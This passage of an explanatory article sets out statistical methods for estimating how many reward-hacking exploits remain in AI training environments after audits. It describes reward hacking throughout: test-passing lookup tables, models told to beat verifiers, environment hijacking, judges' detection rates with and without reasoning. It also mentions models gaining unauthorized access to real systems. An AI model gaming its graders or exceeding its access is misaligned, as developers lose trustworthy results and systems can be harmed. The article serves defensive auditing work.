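# Estimating Undiscovered Exploits in AI Training Environments from Discovery Data

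## Training environments, exploits, and what can be estimated about them

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring program sometimes gives full marks to work that does not do the task. Developers search for such flaws before training begins, but a limited search will usually miss some. The flaws they find can help them judge how many remain. If two people search separately, the less their lists overlap, the more flaws probably remain. Statistical methods can use this overlap to estimate the number remaining, under assumptions that a training environment may or may not satisfy.

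### How a flawed verifier trains a model

A *training environment* has three parts: a task, a workspace in which the model can act, and a grader. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe one environment in which the model must fix a bug in a code repository and the grader runs the repository's tests. In another, the model works in an imitation spreadsheet program and the grader compares its table with a reference solution. Researchers usually call the grader a *verifier*, and it may be an ordinary program or a second AI model. An *episode* is one attempt, from start to reward. The *policy* is the model in training, viewed as something that produces each kind of attempt with some probability.

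Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, set out how a widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) turns rewards into learning. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each attempt, in essence

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

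and adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable. Nothing in the formula depends on how an attempt earned its reward. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.5; if six succeed, each gets about 0.5. A flaw that pays out on a hard task, where honest successes are rare, therefore gets a strong push.

An *exploit* is a distinct way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Suppose the task is to write a function that rewrites search queries, and the tests check sixteen queries. A program containing a table of those sixteen queries and their expected outputs passes every test but cannot rewrite any other query. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a solution of this kind that passes the tests of a public coding benchmark. The table is one exploit. Each episode in which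 the policy submits the table and earns the reward is a *hack*. The task is a *hackable task* even if no model ever submits the table.

NIST, the US standards institute, says that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on such unintended solutions. Even when developers design and check their tasks, they miss some problems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a check of environments before training that caught numerous problems in time to fix them. The check missed others, and the company trained on the affected environments. Anthropic says it has not quantified how effective the check is.

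The harm from a missed flaw varies widely. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks in which researchers made the verifier reward any answer containing a certain word. The policy's rate of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw gave the reward only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a milder result from training a small model twice on 250 programming tasks, once with loose tests and once with stricter ones. The amount of wrong code that the loose tests rewarded stayed flat throughout. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the literature as a whole that harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

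The damage may also reach beyond training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had identified their reinforcement learning environments as one source of the problem.

### Four quantities

Someone who asks how bad an environment still is after an audit may mean any of four things:

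- **The number of exploits left.** Call it K.
- **The share of tasks that are hackable.** This is the number of tasks with at least one remaining exploit, divided by the number of tasks.
- **The chance that the next episode meets an unseen exploit.** If the policy hacks through missed exploit *i* with probability pᵢ per episode, and uses at most one exploit at a time, this chance is U = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K. Statisticians call such a total the *missing mass*.
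- **The number of hacks expected over a whole run.** For M episodes of a policy that never changed, and with every known exploit repaired, it would be M × U.

An environment with more undiscovered exploits can be one where the policy uses them less often. Take two hypothetical environments, each with 200 tasks that the policy attempts equally often. In environment A, the audit missed 40 exploits, each in a different task, and the policy finds each exploit in one of every 5,000 attempts at its task. In environment B, the audit missed one exploit, which the policy uses in one of every five attempts at its task.

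| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits left | 40 | 1 |
| Hackable tasks | 20% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the next episode is a hack | 40 × 1/200 × 1/5,000 = 0.004% | 1/200 × 1/5 = 0.1% |
| Hacks expected in 100,000 episodes, policy unchanged | 4 | 100 |

Environment A has forty times as many exploits as B but one twenty-fifth of the hack rate. Its four expected hacks average a tenth of a hack per exploit, whereas in B one behaviour is rewarded a hundred times, and training responds to repeated reward. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, make the same point about ordinary software, where ten defects behind an obscure configuration menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

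There is some direct evidence that the distinction matters in training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against language-model verifiers. Before training, they measured how often the small model produced each of 14 worthless answer patterns and how often the verifier accepted it. The product of the two rates, multiplied by the number of attempts per training step, gives the expected number of rewarded hacks per step. Exploitation took hold in 12 of their 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest product came first in all 12, while the pattern that the verifier accepted most readily came first in only 6. All 12 were runs on hard problems, as the advantage formula would suggest. The verifiers' flaws were already there, but the untouched model produced only 19 such answers in 174,760, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in its earlier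 training data.

The same runs show why M × U is a poor forecast for a long run. Each pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by the time exploitation set in, and the winning patterns were rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate measured at the start, because each reward made the next more likely. Even without learning, a low rate can produce many hacks over a long run. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that one kind of shortcut succeeded in about 0.01% of training episodes. At that rate, a million episodes would contain about a hundred hacks.

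The number of exploits and the hackable share are properties of the tasks and their verifiers. The chance per episode and the total for a run also depend on the policy, so they change when the model does. Measured values of all four also depend on who searches for exploits. Rajan found about a fifth of 49 tasks hackable with one attacking model and more than half with a stronger one. A percentage alone is therefore close to useless. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends reporting the unit of analysis and the number of independent runs with any rate, and warns against pooling different mechanisms of reward hacking into one figure.

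### What an audit records

An *auditor* is a person, model or program that searches an environment for exploits before training. For example, two auditors might each make 500 attempts on an environment in which the developer has planted five flaws, and log every attempt that earns an undeserved reward. Their logs can be used to make several estimates.

The order of the finds gives the *discovery curve*, which plots the cumulative number of distinct exploits against effort. Growth models from software engineering fit a formula to this curve and extrapolate it to estimate the total number of exploits. The record of who found each exploit gives the overlap between the two auditors, which *capture-recapture* methods use to estimate the same total. Subtracting the number of exploits already found from either total gives an estimate of how many are left.

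An exploit that appears exactly once in the log is a *singleton*. Many singletons suggest that the next hack may well be of a new kind, and missing-mass estimators use the number of singletons. The planted flaws can be used to estimate the auditors' *audit sensitivity*, the share of the exploits present that they find. If they found four of the five planted flaws, their sensitivity is about 80%, provided that real exploits are no harder to find than planted ones. The *detection probability* is the chance that a single auditor finds a particular exploit with a given effort.

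Even when a log records no hacks, the number of attempts gives an upper bound on their rate. When the rate is too low to estimate with a practical number of attempts, a developer can sample from a distribution that makes hacks more common and then correct the estimate for the change in distribution. Stopping rules can use any of these records to compare what further search would probably find with the resources it would require.

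Much of this information is lost if the auditors merge their reports into a list with one line per exploit. Such a list keeps the count and perhaps the dates, but loses the recurrences and usually the finders' names. For this reason, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas restrict their estimator to records of actual encounters and exclude curated lists with a single entry per bug. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026), which studies teams of AI agents that screen items for a human assessor, recommends letting the agents nominate items separately and logging which agent found each one.

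### The statistics behind the estimates

The probability of a hack is the share of episodes that would end in one if a fixed policy made unlimited attempts. An audit provides only a sample of those attempts, such as 1,000 episodes with 3 hacks.

*Maximum likelihood* estimates an unknown as the value that would have made the observed data most probable. If every episode has the same probability p of a hack, a sequence with 3 hacks in 1,000 episodes has probability p³(1 − p)⁹⁹⁷. This is largest at p = 3/1,000, so the estimate is 0.3%. In harder cases, the estimate depends heavily on what the model allows. Suppose a log holds 200 hacks, among them 4 singletons. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that if the model contains only the classes already seen (here, exploits), the maximum-likelihood estimate of the probability that the next hack belongs to a new class is exactly zero. If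 the model also includes a pool of classes each too rare to turn up twice, the estimate from the same log is 4/200, meaning about 2% of hacks would come from exploits not yet seen.

A *confidence interval* shows how far chance in sampling could have moved an estimate. For 3 hacks in 1,000 episodes, the standard exact method gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.9%. Across many repeated samples, at least 95% of the intervals produced this way would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for chance, so if the auditor attempts different things from the policy, collecting ten times more data will narrow the interval without correcting the resulting error.

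Two events are *independent* if the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that both occur is then the product of their probabilities. If two auditors each have a one-half chance of finding an exploit and work independently, both miss it with probability one quarter. If they always find or miss the same exploits, both miss it with probability one half, so adding the second auditor doesn't improve the chance of finding it. Episodes can also depend on one another. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures across eight attempts at the same problem, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. A thousand episodes on ten tasks can therefore provide much less information than a thousand episodes on a thousand tasks.

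### Use on reward exploits so far

Engineers and statisticians developed growth models, capture-recapture estimates and missing-mass estimates for software faults and animal populations. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied any of them to the exploits in a training environment.

The closest existing work does not estimate undiscovered exploits in training environments. Chang and Zhang apply capture-recapture reasoning to AI agents, but their agents look for relevant items, and their worked example uses a hypothetical conference. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses missing-mass estimation to judge how well a machine-learning system's data cover the conditions it will meet in use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known exploits in environments to measure how often models use them, but nobody seems to have used planted exploits to measure how well auditors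 find them. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated the rates of reward exploits while they were still rare in a policy's behaviour, but its estimates early in training were too low by orders of magnitude.

Published audits mostly address undiscovered exploits with a caveat. Rajan calls every count a lower bound for the attacker and checks used, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes its rates the same way. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested verifiers with generated wrong answers and notes that zero errors on those cases does not mean zero errors on all possible answers. Gupta and Joshi's proposed reporting protocol covers error rates and adversarial probes but has no entry for undiscovered exploits. These caveats are correct, but lower bounds cannot show which of two environments has more exploits.

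It is uncertain whether the older methods can do better, because training makes a policy more likely to repeat an exploit that earns a reward. Running into a software bug does not usually make people more likely to run into it again.

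## Turning audit results into a list of distinct exploits

An audit log lists attempts that earned a reward. To estimate what the audit missed, an analyst needs a list of distinct exploits and the number of times each was found. Making this list requires deciding whether each rewarded attempt is an exploit, and then which exploits are the same. In one published audit, the first decision alone changes the count of hackable tasks from 14 to 4.

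### Whether a rewarded attempt is an exploit

A model instructed to cheat will sometimes do the task properly. Rajan measured how often this happens on the 49 tasks mentioned earlier. They come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, and each has tests and a reference fix. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, had to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug. It produced 25 passing patches on 14 tasks. If every passing patch counted as an exploit, 28.6% of the tasks would be hackable.

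Rajan then compared each passing patch with the reference fix. A program first compared the changed lines, ignoring spacing, comments and one trivial difference in wording. If they matched, the patch was the correct fix, not an exploit. For the remaining patches, a second model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked the inputs that the bug report described. The script ran once on each patch and twice on the reference fix, and inputs whose results differed between the two reference runs were discarded. A patch counted as an exploit if any of its remaining results differed from the reference.

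Five of the 25 patches were the reference fix, and on three tasks no other patch had passed. Two more behaved like the reference on every input. The remaining 18 patches covered 11 tasks, so the share of hackable tasks fell to 22.4%.

This attacker had seen the first 30 lines of the reference fix, labelled as the thing to avoid. Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt and three times without it. The correct fix made up 6 of the 141 passing patches with the excerpt, compared with 28 of 91 without it. Rajan suggests that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the fix, though the model may also have memorized some of the benchmark. A policy in training does not normally see the reference fix, so auditors who closely imitate its situation should expect more of these false exploits.

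A patch can also differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. Four of the 49 tasks are hackable if a difference counts only when it occurs on an input from the bug report. A person who read the patches judged 8 tasks hackable. The same 25 patches therefore give a count of 14, 11, 8 or 4, depending on how they are judged.

The range is wider in data that developers have used for training. Rajan ran the comparison on 873 attempts that had passed their tests, taken from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. About 61% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the task describes. No person labelled any of these cases, but a reviewing model classified 6.9% as wrong fixes. A second reviewing model agreed with the first on 79% of the cases it saw. The rate is 6.4% if both models must classify a fix as wrong, and 10.5% if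 only one must.

Some behaviour is an exploit only because the rules disallow it. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* gives no reward to an attempt that finds the solution on the internet, although the benchmark allows internet access. Another developer might consider searching the web a legitimate part of the task. Auditors need a written rule before they start, or two of them may record the same attempt differently.

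### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Many tasks have no reference that a program can compare with an attempt, so auditors ask a language model to judge the attempts. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) report the largest audit of this kind. They collected 1,860 command-line tasks and told three models to pass each verifier without doing the task. The models made more than 40,000 attempts, and a judge model found at least one hack on 395 tasks. After further attempts and some manual checks, 331 of those tasks remained.

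The dataset from that second round contains 4,848 rewarded attempts, of which the judge classified 3,632 as hacks and 1,216 as legitimate solutions. The legitimate share varied widely by attacker, from 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 13% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Logging every rewarded attempt as a hack would have nearly doubled Opus's hack count and barely changed Gemini's.

A judge makes mistakes too, and an analyst who knows its error rates can correct for them. The judge's *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of real hacks that it flags. (Audit sensitivity also counts exploits that never reached the log.) Its *specificity*, Sp, is the share of legitimate solutions that it clears. If a share π of the rewarded attempts are hacks, the judge will flag a share

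q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π),

where the first term counts real hacks and the second counts false alarms. Solving for π gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

A separate experiment by Bercovich and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 scored transcripts for suspicious behaviour, provides realistic error rates. With the threshold set to flag 5% of legitimate transcripts, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks when it could read the attacker's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the actions. Suppose a judge with these error rates flags 300 of 1,000 rewarded attempts. The corrected share of hacks is 0.25/0.77, or about 32%, if the judge could read the reasoning, and twice as high, at 0.25/0.39 or about 64%, if it saw only the actions.

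False alarms make up a larger share of the flags when the flag rate is low. If the first judge flags only 60 of 1,000 attempts, the corrected share is 0.01/0.77, or 1.3%, and about 49 of the 60 flags would be false alarms.

Dividing by Se + Sp − 1 also magnifies sampling error. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small detector on the same dataset. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 83% of hacks from full transcripts but only 9% after they removed the reasoning. Without the reasoning, Se + Sp − 1 is about 0.035, so the correction multiplies any sampling error in q by about 28, and the corrected estimate is practically worthless.

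The formula requires error rates for the judge that produced the flags, measured against labels more accurate than that judge's own. The published figures for the terminal audit meet neither condition. The monitoring experiment used a different prompt from the audit and treated the audit judge's verdicts as correct, so its 82% figure measures agreement between two judges. The experiment also reports a sensitivity of 62% for transcripts in which a model had rewritten explicit references to hacking. Putting that figure and the audit's 75% flag rate into the formula gives 0.70/0.57, or 123% of rewarded attempts being hacks, which is impossible.

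A check by hand is better evidence. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, a later paper from largely the same team, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) report that they inspected the first 49 environments with a flagged hack and found no false positives. This supports the judge's flags, but it doesn't show how many of the 1,216 attempts judged legitimate were really hacks, which is needed to calculate the sensitivity.

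The judge's mistakes also add up when auditors count hackable tasks. Suppose ten attackers honestly solve a task with a sound verifier, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each solution. The chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and one flag is enough to list the task as hackable. An auditor who makes many attempts per task should therefore separately confirm each task listed as hackable.

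### When two exploits are the same

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that capture-recapture cannot work for security flaws in ordinary software. The method requires recognizing when the same item has been caught twice, as an ecologist can with a marked fish, but a tester who makes a program crash twice often cannot tell whether the crashes come from one flaw or two. Spring argues that the common rule, which counts them as one flaw if one fix would remove both, does not solve this because someone must still decide whether changes to several lines of code are one fix or two. Whether something counts as a flaw also depends on the owner's security policy. Spring also objects that the two samples are not statistically independent, which no definition of "the same flaw" can fix.

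Exploits have no natural unit, but an estimate of their number can still be useful if the auditor decides in advance when two findings count as the same exploit and reads the result as the number of exploits under that rule. The main options are to count by task, by mechanism or by repair.

Counting by task is the easiest method, and it is the right choice for estimating the hackable share. But a task with several exploits counts only once, and still counts once after the developer has repaired all but one of them. Zhong and colleagues describe a task with three separate exploits, but even these are hard to identify consistently. The paper's figure and text describe the three differently, and only one is clearly the same in both.

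Counting by mechanism groups exploits that work in a similar way, wherever they occur. Bercovich and colleagues sort their hacks into 11 categories, the largest of which covers solutions that pass the tests with no real logic behind them. These categories are useful for description but unsuitable for estimation. They overlap, with 6,447 labels on 3,632 hacks, so a hack can belong to more than one. One category describes how the model presented its work rather than how it earned the reward. The categories are also so broad that even the rarest contains 38 hacks. Estimators of the unseen rely on classes observed only once or twice, so here they would estimate zero undiscovered mechanisms, which would give no information about the number of undiscovered exploits.

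Counting exploits by repair comes closest to measuring how much repair work remains, which is what a developer wants to know. The result can differ greatly from a count by task. For example, KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code, uses one verifier for all 100 of its first-level tasks, so a single flaw in the verifier can make all 100 tasks hackable but need only one repair.

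An auditor can make the repair rule fairly precise by running code. For each exploit, someone writes the smallest repair that blocks it while still accepting known legitimate solutions. The auditor then tries every exploit against every repair, and merges two exploits if each one's repair also blocks the other. Ten exploits need ten repairs and a hundred runs. Occasionally exploit A will match B and B will match C, but A will not match C. The auditor needs a rule for such chains, such as treating all three as one exploit.

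A repaired verifier must still accept legitimate solutions, because one that rejects everything blocks every exploit and would merge them all into one. In one of Zhong and colleagues' automatic repair runs on KernelBench, the final verifier rejected every legitimate solution in the test set until a further edit relaxed it. The auditor also should not ask a model whether a repair works. Rajan ran the tests that a judge had endorsed as blocking an exploit, and the judge was right in 31 of the 61 cases that execution could decide.

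The word "smallest" leaves Spring's difficulty unresolved. Zhong and colleagues collected eight publicly documented exploits for Terminal-Bench, a family of command-line tasks, and noted that all eight are variations on hijacking the environment or the software it depends on. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 descriptions of the same eight on 102 tasks. Moving the verifier into a separate container cut the share of successful attempts from 95% to 18%. A developer who makes that one change might count most of the eight as one exploit, while one who patches them individually would count eight. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand whether a change to the whole architecture counts as a repair.

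### One audit with three totals

Three papers from overlapping teams report the terminal audit, and each gives a different number of hackable tasks. All three name the same three attacking models and five source benchmarks, including SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks.

| | Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 |
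|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable tasks | 331 | 323 | 409 |
| Tasks audited | 1,860 | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Share hackable | 17.8% | 16.4% | 22.0% |
| Hackable in SETA | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| Hackable in the other four benchmarks | 90 | 85 | 171 |
| Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 14 of 89 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |
| Hacks | 3,632 | 3,632 | 3,632 |

The two denominators differ because one counts repeated tasks. The five benchmarks contain 1,968 tasks in total, but Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 with the original Terminal-Bench and another source shares 20, which leaves 1,860 distinct tasks. The June paper removed repeats from the hackable tasks but not from the total, so its 16% is slightly too low. Dividing the 323 hackable tasks by 1,860 gives 17.4%.

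The drop from 331 to 323 tasks has no published explanation. The June paper has three fewer SETA tasks and five fewer from the other benchmarks, but the same number of hacks. Either the eight missing tasks contributed no hacks or nobody updated the hack total.

The rise to 409 is harder to account for. The SETA count stayed at 238, while the combined count for the other four benchmarks doubled and the count for one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, more than tripled. Yet Zeng and colleagues report the same 3,632 hacks, from the same 4,848 rewarded attempts, and the same check of 49 environments. If every hackable task has at least one hack in the total, the same hacks cannot come from both 323 tasks and 409. Looser confirmation could not fully explain the increase either, since the April paper had only 395 candidates before it confirmed any. The October paper doesn't explain the higher count,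 and elsewhere it gives the number of SETA tasks as 241.

The higher figure could still be closer to the truth about the tasks. Zhong and colleagues later had Gemini 3.1 Pro attack 77 tasks from the two Terminal-Bench versions, 28 of which the audit had listed as hackable. With three new attempts per task, a judge confirmed hacks on about 36. Pooling three such rounds raised the number to about 51. The prompt and the judge had changed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the audit missed many hackable tasks. More searching could plausibly have raised the Terminal-Bench 2.0 figure from 13 to 47, though it should also have increased the total of 3,632 hacks.

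Bercovich and colleagues' 331 of 1,860 is the safest figure to use in calculations, because their paper gives a full breakdown and describes how the team confirmed the tasks. Their dataset is public, so recounting the distinct tasks among its hacks could show which total the data support. None of the counts applies to the current benchmark, because version 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review (*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, 2026).

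### How false singletons inflate an estimate

Mistakes in merging findings distort the estimate of unseen exploits more than they distort the list itself. A common estimate of the number of unseen exploits is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of exploits seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Because f₁ is squared, wrongly counting even a few exploits as seen once can change the estimate substantially.

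A hypothetical log contains 60 hacks that use 12 distinct exploits. Four exploits appear once, four appear twice, and the other four appear 6, 10, 14 and 18 times. The estimated number of unseen exploits is 16/8, or 2. If the auditors write free-text descriptions, the exploit that appeared 6 times could end up under six different names. The list would then lose one common exploit and gain six singletons. The table shows how this error and two smaller ones change the estimated number of unseen exploits and the chance that the next hack uses a new exploit, with that chance again estimated as singletons divided by hacks.

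| | Exploits listed | Singletons | Seen twice | Estimated unseen | Chance that the next hack is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct list | 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6.7% |
| One exploit listed under six names | 17 | 10 | 4 | 12.5 | 16.7% |
| One exploit seen twice, listed as two | 13 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 10% |
| Two singletons wrongly merged | 11 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 3.3% |

Listing one exploit under six names adds five lines to the list but multiplies the estimate of undiscovered exploits by more than six. Splitting an exploit seen *m* times (with *m* greater than 2) into *m* singletons adds (2f₁m + m²)/(2f₂) to the estimate. A single wrong decision about two log entries can change the estimate from 2 to 6 or to 0.4. When two people disagree about a merge, the auditor should report the estimate with and without it.

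Legitimate solutions that auditors mistake for exploits can push an estimate in either direction. If each appears only once, they add singletons and raise the estimate. But different auditors often arrive at the same correct fix, which creates false overlap between their lists and lowers the estimate. Suppose two auditors each find 20 exploits, with 5 in common. The basic capture-recapture estimate of the total is 20 × 20/5 = 80. If both also list the same five correct fixes, each list grows to 25 with 10 in common, and the estimate falls to 25 × 25/10 = 62.5.

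Auditors can revisit these decisions only if they have kept the attempts themselves. In a smaller audit of 16 tasks, Rajan stored only excerpts of the exploit files, so can say only that between 2 and 4 of the tasks are hackable. In the SWE-bench audit, the repair program looked up exploits by their position in a results file that a later run had overwritten. As a result, 19 of the 20 exploit texts it used differed from the ones Rajan had verified, and the program raised no error.

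## Fitting growth models to the rate of discovery

Auditors can look at how quickly their list of distinct exploits grew. Suppose an audit finds 19 exploits in its first 1,000 attempts and 7 new ones in the next 1,000. If the auditor searched the same way throughout, the drop suggests that the first 1,000 attempts had already found many of the exploits this kind of search could find. A steeper drop would suggest that fewer remain.

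Software engineers built *reliability growth models* on this idea to predict how a program becomes more reliable as testers find and fix its faults. Each model assumes a shape for the discovery curve, and the choice of shape can affect the prediction as much as the data does.

### Models with a finite total

In 1972, Jelinski and Moranda proposed a model in which a program starts with N faults, each with the same small chance φ of turning up in any unit of testing. Testers fix each fault as they find it, so after i finds the rate of discovery is (N − i)φ, and the average wait for the next find is 1/((N − i)φ). With 30 faults and a 0.1% chance per attempt for each, the first find takes about 33 attempts on average. When 4 faults remain, the next find takes 250 attempts on average. The analyst estimates N and φ from the observed waits by maximum likelihood.

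Auditors can use this model without repairing anything, provided they ignore repeat finds, because the rate depends only on the exploits they have not yet found. (Repairs that change the environment need separate treatment.)

Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, modelled the expected discovery curve directly. Let m(t) be the expected number of exploits found after effort t, and let a be the expected total. On average a − m exploits remain, and each turns up at a rate b per unit of effort, so the curve rises at the rate

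dm/dt = b(a − m).

Starting from zero finds, the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

The curve climbs quickly at first and levels off at a. The actual number of finds follows a *Poisson* distribution around the expected number, m(t), with a standard deviation equal to the square root of m(t). If m(t) is 25, the actual number will typically be within about 5 of it.

For an audit, a is the number of exploits that this auditor would find with unlimited effort. This number excludes any exploit that needs a trick the auditor would never try, even if the policy might easily find it. When b is small, it is roughly the probability of finding a given exploit with one unit of effort. Since the model has only one b, it treats every exploit as equally easy to find.

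### Estimating the total from two halves

The Goel-Okumoto model gives a simple formula when an auditor splits the search into two halves of equal effort. Let s be the probability that an exploit escapes one half. The first half should find a(1 − s) exploits and miss as. The second half should then find as(1 − s), so dividing the second count by the first gives s. With two counts and two unknowns, maximum likelihood makes the expected counts equal the observed ones, n₁ and n₂. This gives s = n₂/n₁ and

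a = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂).

Subtracting the exploits already found leaves n₂² / (n₁ − n₂).

In the hypothetical audit, s is 7/19, so an exploit has a 37% chance of remaining undiscovered after 1,000 attempts, and b is about 0.1% per attempt. The estimated total is 19²/(19 − 7), or 30.1. The auditor has found 26, so about 4 remain.

This estimate is very sensitive to the number of finds in the second half. If the second half had produced 10 finds, the estimate would be about 11 remaining exploits. With 15 finds, it would be about 56. With 19 or more, the rate of discovery would not have fallen, and there would be no finite estimate.

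The denominator of the formula is the difference between two counts, and chance affects both. For 19 and 7 the difference is 12, with a standard error of about 5. Assuming the model is correct and taking the 26 finds as given, an exact 95% interval for the second half's discovery rate runs from 13% to 92% of the first half's. The corresponding number of remaining exploits ranges from fewer than one to more than 130.

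The problem is worse when discoveries decline more slowly. If the expected counts are 19 in the first half and 15 in the second, then in about 27% of audits the second half would, by chance alone, yield at least as many discoveries as the first. Those audits would give no finite estimate, even though the environment's total is finite.

Recording the exact point at which each find occurred uses more of the data, but the estimate can still be infinite. Maximum likelihood gives a finite estimate only if the average find came before the midpoint of the search. In *Estimating the parameters of a non-homogeneous Poisson-process model for software reliability*, Hossain and Dahiya (1993) studied when the estimates are finite, positive and unique, and suggested a modified model.

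*On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves that the parameter estimates do not converge on the true values as the observation period goes to infinity. The model allows only a finite number of finds, so more searching eventually brings no more data. This matters less to an auditor, because the parameter a is an average over hypothetical environments of the same kind, while the auditor wants the number of exploits in one particular environment. An auditor who searched long enough to exhaust that environment could count the exploits directly, at least those within the auditor's reach.

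### A model with no finite total

Musa and Okumoto proposed a different curve in 1984. In the Jelinski-Moranda model, each find lowers the discovery rate by the same amount, so the rate eventually reaches zero. In the Musa-Okumoto model, each find lowers the rate by the same percentage, so it never does. If the rate starts at λ₀ and falls to λ₀e^(−θm) after m finds, the curve is

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt),

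which keeps rising, ever more slowly, without limit.

Fitted to the same 19 and 7 finds, this logarithmic curve has a θ of about 0.084, so each find lowers the rate by about 8%. Both this curve and the Goel-Okumoto curve pass exactly through the two observed totals, so these counts give no reason to prefer either. But the Goel-Okumoto curve predicts that the auditor will never find more than about 4 further exploits, while the logarithmic curve predicts 26 more by the time the search reaches ten times its original length and 54 by a hundred times.

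The forecasts differ less when the curves are extrapolated less far. The table shows how many new exploits each curve predicts for another 2,000 attempts, which would double the length of the audit.

| Finds in the second half | Exploits left (Goel-Okumoto) | Finds in 2,000 more attempts (Goel-Okumoto) | Finds in 2,000 more attempts (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 11 | 8 | 12 |
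| 15 | 56 | 21 | 23 |
| 19 | No finite estimate | 38 | 38 |

When the second half produces 15 finds, the two curves give nearly the same forecast, although one implies that 56 exploits remain and the other implies no limit. A discovery curve is therefore better evidence about the next few thousand attempts than about the total number of exploits.

Something similar happens with real tasks. Zhong and colleagues repeatedly attacked 77 Terminal-Bench tasks and found about 36 hackable tasks after one round and about 51 after three. They did not fit a growth model, but their rounded counts are enough for a rough calculation. The Goel-Okumoto curve gives a total of about 53 hackable tasks, so three more rounds would find fewer than 2 new ones. The logarithmic curve predicts about 10 new ones in the same three rounds. That curve can't hold indefinitely, since it would eventually pass 77, but the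 attacker might well find 10 more before then. Running three more rounds would be an inexpensive way to test the two predictions.

### When some exploits are harder to find

Adams (1984) studied how often individual faults in IBM's mainframe software caused failures. The data were unusually good because IBM tracked machine usage to bill its customers, whereas most fault records include no measure of usage (Jones, 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*). Adams estimated that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running, while the most troublesome would do so every year or two.

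In large systems, the failure rate falls roughly as k/t as testers remove faults, where t is the amount of testing and k is a constant. Testers quickly remove the common faults but keep finding rare ones for a very long time. If all faults were equally easy to find, the rate would fall exponentially. Summing k/t over time shows that the total number of failures grows logarithmically, so on this evidence the Musa-Okumoto curve, which is logarithmic, is the better default. However, the evidence comes from faults in operating systems, and nobody has published a comparable distribution for exploits.

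The two-halves formula can be badly wrong when some exploits are easier to find than others. Suppose an environment has 17 easy exploits, each with an 84% chance of turning up in half an audit, and 100 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, the auditor would find 19 exploits in the first half and 7 in the second. The formula again gives about 4 left, but the true number is about 91. If the auditor doubled the length of the audit, they would find about 9 more, while the Goel-Okumoto curve predicts 3.5 and the logarithmic curve predicts 7.6.

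An auditor who assumes that all exploits are equally easy to find will generally underestimate the total. Those 91 exploits may not matter, however, because the policy may rarely use them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that turning a fault count into a failure rate requires an operational profile, a description of how people use the software. For a training environment, the equivalent is how often the policy uses each exploit.

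### Measuring effort and keeping the search the same

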